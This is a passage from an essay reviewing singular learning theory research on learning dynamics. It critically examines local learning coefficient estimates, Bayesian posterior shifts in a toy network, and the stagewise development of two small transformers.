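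The matrix W contains one arrow in a plane for each of the six input numbers, and b is a list of six biases. Chen and colleagues proved that various arrangements of the arrows as regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. In a pentagon the network represents five of the numbers and ignores the sixth, and in a hexagon it represents all six. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and an LLC of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and an LLC of 8.5. The hexagon's LLC is 1.5 higher because it fixes three quantities that are free in the pentagon (the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias), and each adds ½.

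The formula predicts that the posterior will move from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 601 examples. Without the constant term, the prediction would be 445. Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior for ten datasets of each size, and the shift appeared between 600 and 700 examples.

This agreement supports the theory only if the sampling program used the whole squared error, as the paper's free energy calculation does. But the paper defines the model's probabilities with half the squared error. With the half included, the formula would predict a shift near 1,317.

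The researchers then trained the network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples. In one experiment they started 30 runs near a square arrangement to make transitions easier to see, but most of the runs had none. In another, they started 400 runs from weights sampled from the posterior for 100 examples. The loss plateaued at the same polygons and polygon variants that organise the posterior. Chen and colleagues recorded eight kinds of transition between these arrangements, and the estimated LLC rose in every one.

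Chen and colleagues propose that transitions in training generally have a matching shift in the posterior, which they call a *Bayesian antecedent*. In their calculations, six of the eight transitions appear to have one, and the results for the other two are inconclusive. But such a match is easy to get. With loss gaps this small and equal constants, the formula predicts a shift at some number of examples whenever the new arrangement has a lower loss and a higher LLC. Since training lowers the loss anyway, the comparison mainly tests whether the LLC rises. Some of the predicted shifts also fall below 400 examples, where they advise against reading much into the formula.

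The match fails in the opposite direction, because Chen and colleagues never saw the clearest shift in the posterior, from pentagon to hexagon, happen in training. Their formula gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon over the pentagon at 1,000 examples, yet training runs that reached the pentagon either stayed there or moved to a variant of it. They say that the two kinds of transition need not be related, since a barrier of high loss may separate the region that dominates the posterior from the one that replaces it. The toy network is therefore good evidence that the same critical points matter in both training and the posterior, but weak evidence that the same transitions matter in both.

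### Ten stages in two models

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied the method to two transformers, the type of attention-based network behind language models. One was the attention-only language model with about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned a form of linear regression. Each of its inputs was a series of examples in which a number y was a weighted sum of several numbers x, plus noise. The coefficients changed from one series to the next, so the model had to infer them from earlier examples in the series.

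The researchers estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off. Then they looked for changes in what each model did and how it did it.

| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses tokens' positions; learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
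| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form; in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Ignores the examples and predicts about zero |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from the examples |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many scaling weights go to zero |
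| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The loss of scaling weights spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant found |

Some of these matches are precise. Near the end of LM1, the language model's predictions came closest to simple token-pair statistics. Deleting its information about position made no difference until the end of LM1, and then increasingly harmed its predictions. The regression model's predictions were closest to zero, the best prediction without using the examples, shortly after the end of LR1.

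Other changes cross the stage boundaries. The heads that later make up the induction circuit began to read from and write to shared directions during LM2, before their attention patterns changed. Attention to the previous token then rose through both LM3 and LM4. The circuit therefore took shape over three stages, with a boundary between its two halves, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a separate structure forms in each stage.

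LM5 takes up two-thirds of the language model's training, and the loss fell almost twice as much in it as in LM3, so the model must have learned something there that the researchers' tests did not detect. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim to have found every important change. They found accompanying changes in eight of the ten stages, but that result is hard to judge without repeating the search with randomly placed boundaries to see how often it succeeds. Both models changed a great deal early in training, and a researcher with enough measures could probably find some change in most intervals.

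### How firm the boundaries are

The boundaries' positions depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the choice of time axis, and the tolerance for calling a slope zero. Hoogland and colleagues list all four choices. They measure the slope against the logarithm of time, which can create a plateau at the start of a steady rise, as it did for the single-layer linear network.

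The slope of the LLC is zero on either axis wherever the LLC switches between rising and falling. Four of the eight boundaries are such turning points: those on either side of LM3, between LR2 and LR3, and between LR4 and LR5. The other four each separate two rises or two falls, and they depend much more on the researchers' choices.

Hoogland and colleagues trained each model with five random seeds. The language model went through LM1 to LM4 in every run, although LM5 split into further stages in three of them. The regression model went through all five of its stages in every run. Random variation between runs is therefore unlikely to have produced the main boundaries. However, each model's runs all used the same data and architecture, and Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that other models would develop in the same way.

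The repeats also help show whether the smallest changes are real. In the regression model, estimates of the same LLC with different random numbers had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. This is more than the rise of 3.56 in LR5, so one run would not be enough to be confident that LR5 was real.

### What the estimate counts

For models of this size, nobody can calculate the LLC exactly. The researchers estimate it by starting at a checkpoint and taking many small, noisy steps, with a spring-like force that pulls the weights back towards the start. The estimate is

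λ̂ = N × (average loss during the steps − loss at the checkpoint),

where N sets how strongly the loss guides the steps. The more degenerate the surroundings, the more easily the steps find weights with a low loss, and the lower the estimate. Without the spring, a quadratic direction contributes ½ and a quartic direction ¼, as they should.

The spring changes this. With a spring of strength k, a quadratic direction with curvature h contributes

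½ × Nh/(Nh + k).

When Nh equals k, the contribution is ¼, so an ordinary direction with modest curvature looks like a quartic one. For the language model, N was about 22 and k about 100, so a direction needed a curvature of about 5 to contribute half its full value. The estimate rose by about 58 over training, whereas 3 million quadratic directions contributing their full value would give 1.5 million. The estimate therefore reflects how many directions are sharply curved as well as how many are degenerate.

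Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with direct measures of curvature in the regression model. The two often moved in different directions, and the curvature measures revealed only one of the four boundaries, which is evidence that the LLC adds information. But the sharpest directions dominate these curvature measures, whereas the spring mainly affects weakly curved directions, so the comparison does not rule out that some boundaries depend on the spring. Repeating the estimates with several spring strengths at every checkpoint would show which ones do.

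Another difficulty is that the theory defines the LLC only at a minimum, and a network in the middle of training is not at one. If the loss slopes downhill, the noisy steps drift that way and lower the estimate, by (Ns)²/k for a constant slope s. Chen and colleagues obtained some negative estimates even in their toy network, though they attribute these to very degenerate arrangements and unsuitable settings. In the transformers, a strong enough spring kept the estimates stable, which is reassuring but does not show that they are LLCs. In the first version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues admit that "our methodology goes beyond what is justified by the theoretical foundations".

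They suggest that the estimate may be the LLC of some other potential, one that has a critical point at the current weights. Nobody has yet constructed such a potential, but if someone did, training would look much more like Thom's picture of a state resting in a slowly changing landscape.

### When the LLC falls

The three stages with a falling LLC are the hardest to explain. In deep linear networks, training adds one pattern after another, so solutions become more complex. The standard example of a Bayesian shift also goes from a simple region to a complex one. (The 2025 paper at one point describes such a series as a move between "increasingly degenerate" regions, but by its own definition a rising LLC means less degeneracy.)

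In LM3, LR3 and LR4 both the loss and the LLC fell. If the constants are equal, a region with a lower loss and a lower LLC is more probable at every n, so the posterior never shifts towards it as n grows. A shift requires the smaller terms to favour the old region. For example, if two regions have the same loss and the new one has an LLC 1.57 lower but a constant 10 higher, the new region becomes more probable at about 584 examples. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that a full theoretical account of these stages is an open problem.

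They offer a plausible partial explanation for the regression model. When many of its scaling weights go to zero, other weights that feed into the same channels stop affecting the output. That adds directions in which the loss does not change, which should lower the LLC. For LM3, they suggest only that interaction between heads may be responsible. An experimenter could test the explanation for LR3 and LR4 by keeping the scaling weights from shrinking and checking whether the LLC still falls.

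### From "drives" to "and"

The paper changed considerably between versions. The first, from February 2024, reported that in-context learning emerges in discrete developmental stages, and included only one run of the language model. A workshop version by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, focused on that model. A later version was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The version published in 2025 replaced "Drives" with "and", and its abstract calls the findings "suggestive evidence" of a link between degeneracy and development.

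The published title fits the experiments better. The experiments show that changes in the estimated LLC coincide with changes in structure and behaviour, and the researchers leave the search for a causal connection to future work. The two could change together because a new circuit changes the shape of the loss around the weights, without that shape influencing the circuit. A first test of whether the LLC follows the circuit would be to delay the induction circuit by withholding the reward for copying, as Şahin and colleagues did, and see whether the boundaries around LM3 and LM4 move with it. Showing that degeneracy drives development would be much harder, because it would require a way to change the degeneracy without directly changing what the network learns.

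### Orderly curves from random walks

The first version used a second method to find stages. The researchers recorded each model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at every checkpoint, which turns training into a path through a high-dimensional space. *Principal component analysis* finds the few directions in which the path varies most, so it can be plotted in two or three dimensions. They looked for moments when the path seemed to circle a fixed point or turn back sharply in all three planes formed by the top three directions. They called these moments *forms*, borrowing Thom's word. A sharp turning point in such a path is also called a cusp, but it is a feature of the plotted curve and doesn't involve two control variables, as the cusp catastrophe does.

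The language model had forms at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the stage boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. One form was associated with predicting that a new word comes next and the other with repeated token pairs. The regression model's forms at 2,500, 34,500 and 106,100 are only loosely close to the boundaries at 1,000, 40,000 and 126,000. A fourth, at 168,900, falls in the middle of stage LR4, which the researchers take as a hint of a further stage.

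Hoogland and colleagues warn in the first version that principal component analysis also produces smooth, orderly curves like theirs from a high-dimensional random walk, in which every step is pure chance. The first component traces half a cosine wave over the course of the walk, the second a whole wave, and the third a wave and a half. Plotted against each other, the first two form a parabola with a clear turning point halfway through, although nothing about the walk changed at that point. The researchers say such curves should be the null hypothesis, the result to expect unless there is evidence for something else.

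In a long random walk, component number k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variation, so the first three account for 61, 15 and 7 percent. In their results, the first three accounted for 56, 15 and 7 percent for the language model, and 65, 8 and 5 percent for the regression model. Because a random walk produces nearly the same shares as the language model, an orderly path with a few strong components is not evidence of stages, though the match does not prove that the model's training resembled a random walk.

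In their defence, the researchers point out that only some portions of their curves look like cosines and that a form has to appear in all three planes at once. The second requirement is a real constraint, because perfect cosines pass the test halfway through in two of the planes but fail in the third, where the path has an inflection instead of a bend. But training is noisy, the researchers smoothed the paths, and the checkpoints were not evenly spaced, so forms might still appear by chance. Running the same search on simulated random walks, with the same smoothing and spacing, would show how often they do. The 2025 version divides training into stages using the LLC alone.

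### Bayesian theory and gradient descent

The most basic objection to the programme is still that networks are not trained by Bayesian inference. The programme's founders raised this problem themselves, noting that a single training run is more like the path of one particle than a phase transition in physics. They nevertheless conjectured that most of the events researchers call phase transitions in training are transitions in the sense of singular learning theory, because the shape of the loss governs both.

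Even if they share a cause, the posterior and gradient descent may behave differently. The posterior depends on the total volume of good weights in each region, however hard they are to reach, while gradient descent depends on the slope along one path. The pentagon and the hexagon illustrate this difference. The theory also has no term for the size of the starting weights or the length of training, both of which strongly affect when a plateau ends.

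Some sympathetic critics doubt that the programme should focus mainly on transitions. They think singular learning theory might explain why networks generalize to new examples whether or not they learn in stages, and that this would be the more important result.

The rival account, escape from saddles, deals with gradient descent directly. It too predicts that loss falls while complexity rises, so stages with this pattern do not favour either theory. Hoogland and colleagues doubt that its simple form applies to their language model, because the loss curve lacks the clear plateaus that a critical point would cause. They suggest that parts of the model may be at critical points for parts of the data.

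*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026) reports more specific evidence for saddles in a transformer that learns to predict line breaks. The model develops an internal count of the characters in a line. Removing the directions that carry this count does no harm early in training, but does increasing harm as the structure forms. During the transition, the attention weights change in only a few directions, and the loss briefly has a direction of negative curvature, as it does near a saddle. Smaller starting weights also slow the transition, though a full test of saddle escape would measure the wait before the transition separately from its duration. An LLC curve would reveal neither the negative curvature nor the effect of the starting weights.

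### Single heads and shifts in the data

The same group later examined smaller parts of a model. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) let only one attention head vary during the noisy steps, or measured the loss on only one kind of text. In a two-layer language model, the heads gradually took on different roles during training, and the curves helped the researchers find a previously undescribed circuit for common sequences of tokens. This partly answers the complaint that a single number for 3 million weights cannot show what is changing. But having many more curves to examine also makes researchers more likely to find a plateau by chance.

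*Susceptibilities* measure how a part of the model would respond if the data changed slightly. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced them for language models in *Structural Inference*. Suppose an experimenter replaces a small share δ of the training text with computer code. Let D be the difference between the loss on code and the loss on the original text, and let φ be some property of one attention head. To first order, the average of φ over the noisy steps changes by

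−N × δ × (covariance of φ and D).

The experimenter can calculate this covariance from the original steps, without training the model again. Of the measurements in this research, susceptibilities come closest to one of Gilmore's flags, the divergence of linear response, with the data as a genuine control variable. But they predict only how the weights around one checkpoint would respond, not where training on the altered text would lead, and a small response cannot reveal hysteresis.

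In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), Wang, Baker and colleagues plotted these measurements. Each token in its context has a list of susceptibilities, one for each part of the model. A program called UMAP draws the tokens as points on a plane, placing those with similar lists close together. During training, the cloud of points develops a recognisable shape, which the researchers call a "body plan". Its development shows the induction circuit forming. Tokens that involve counting spaces form a separate outgrowth, the "spacing fin".

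The spacing fin is a real gain if tests on the model confirm that the parts involved count spaces, because the method would then have found a structure nobody was looking for. The resemblance to an embryo is much weaker evidence. UMAP is designed to keep near neighbours together, but the distances between groups and the overall outline depend partly on its settings. Thom proposed that the shapes in an embryo come from a short mathematical list, but nothing comparable limits the shapes UMAP can draw, so the body plan cannot show that a model develops as an embryo does.
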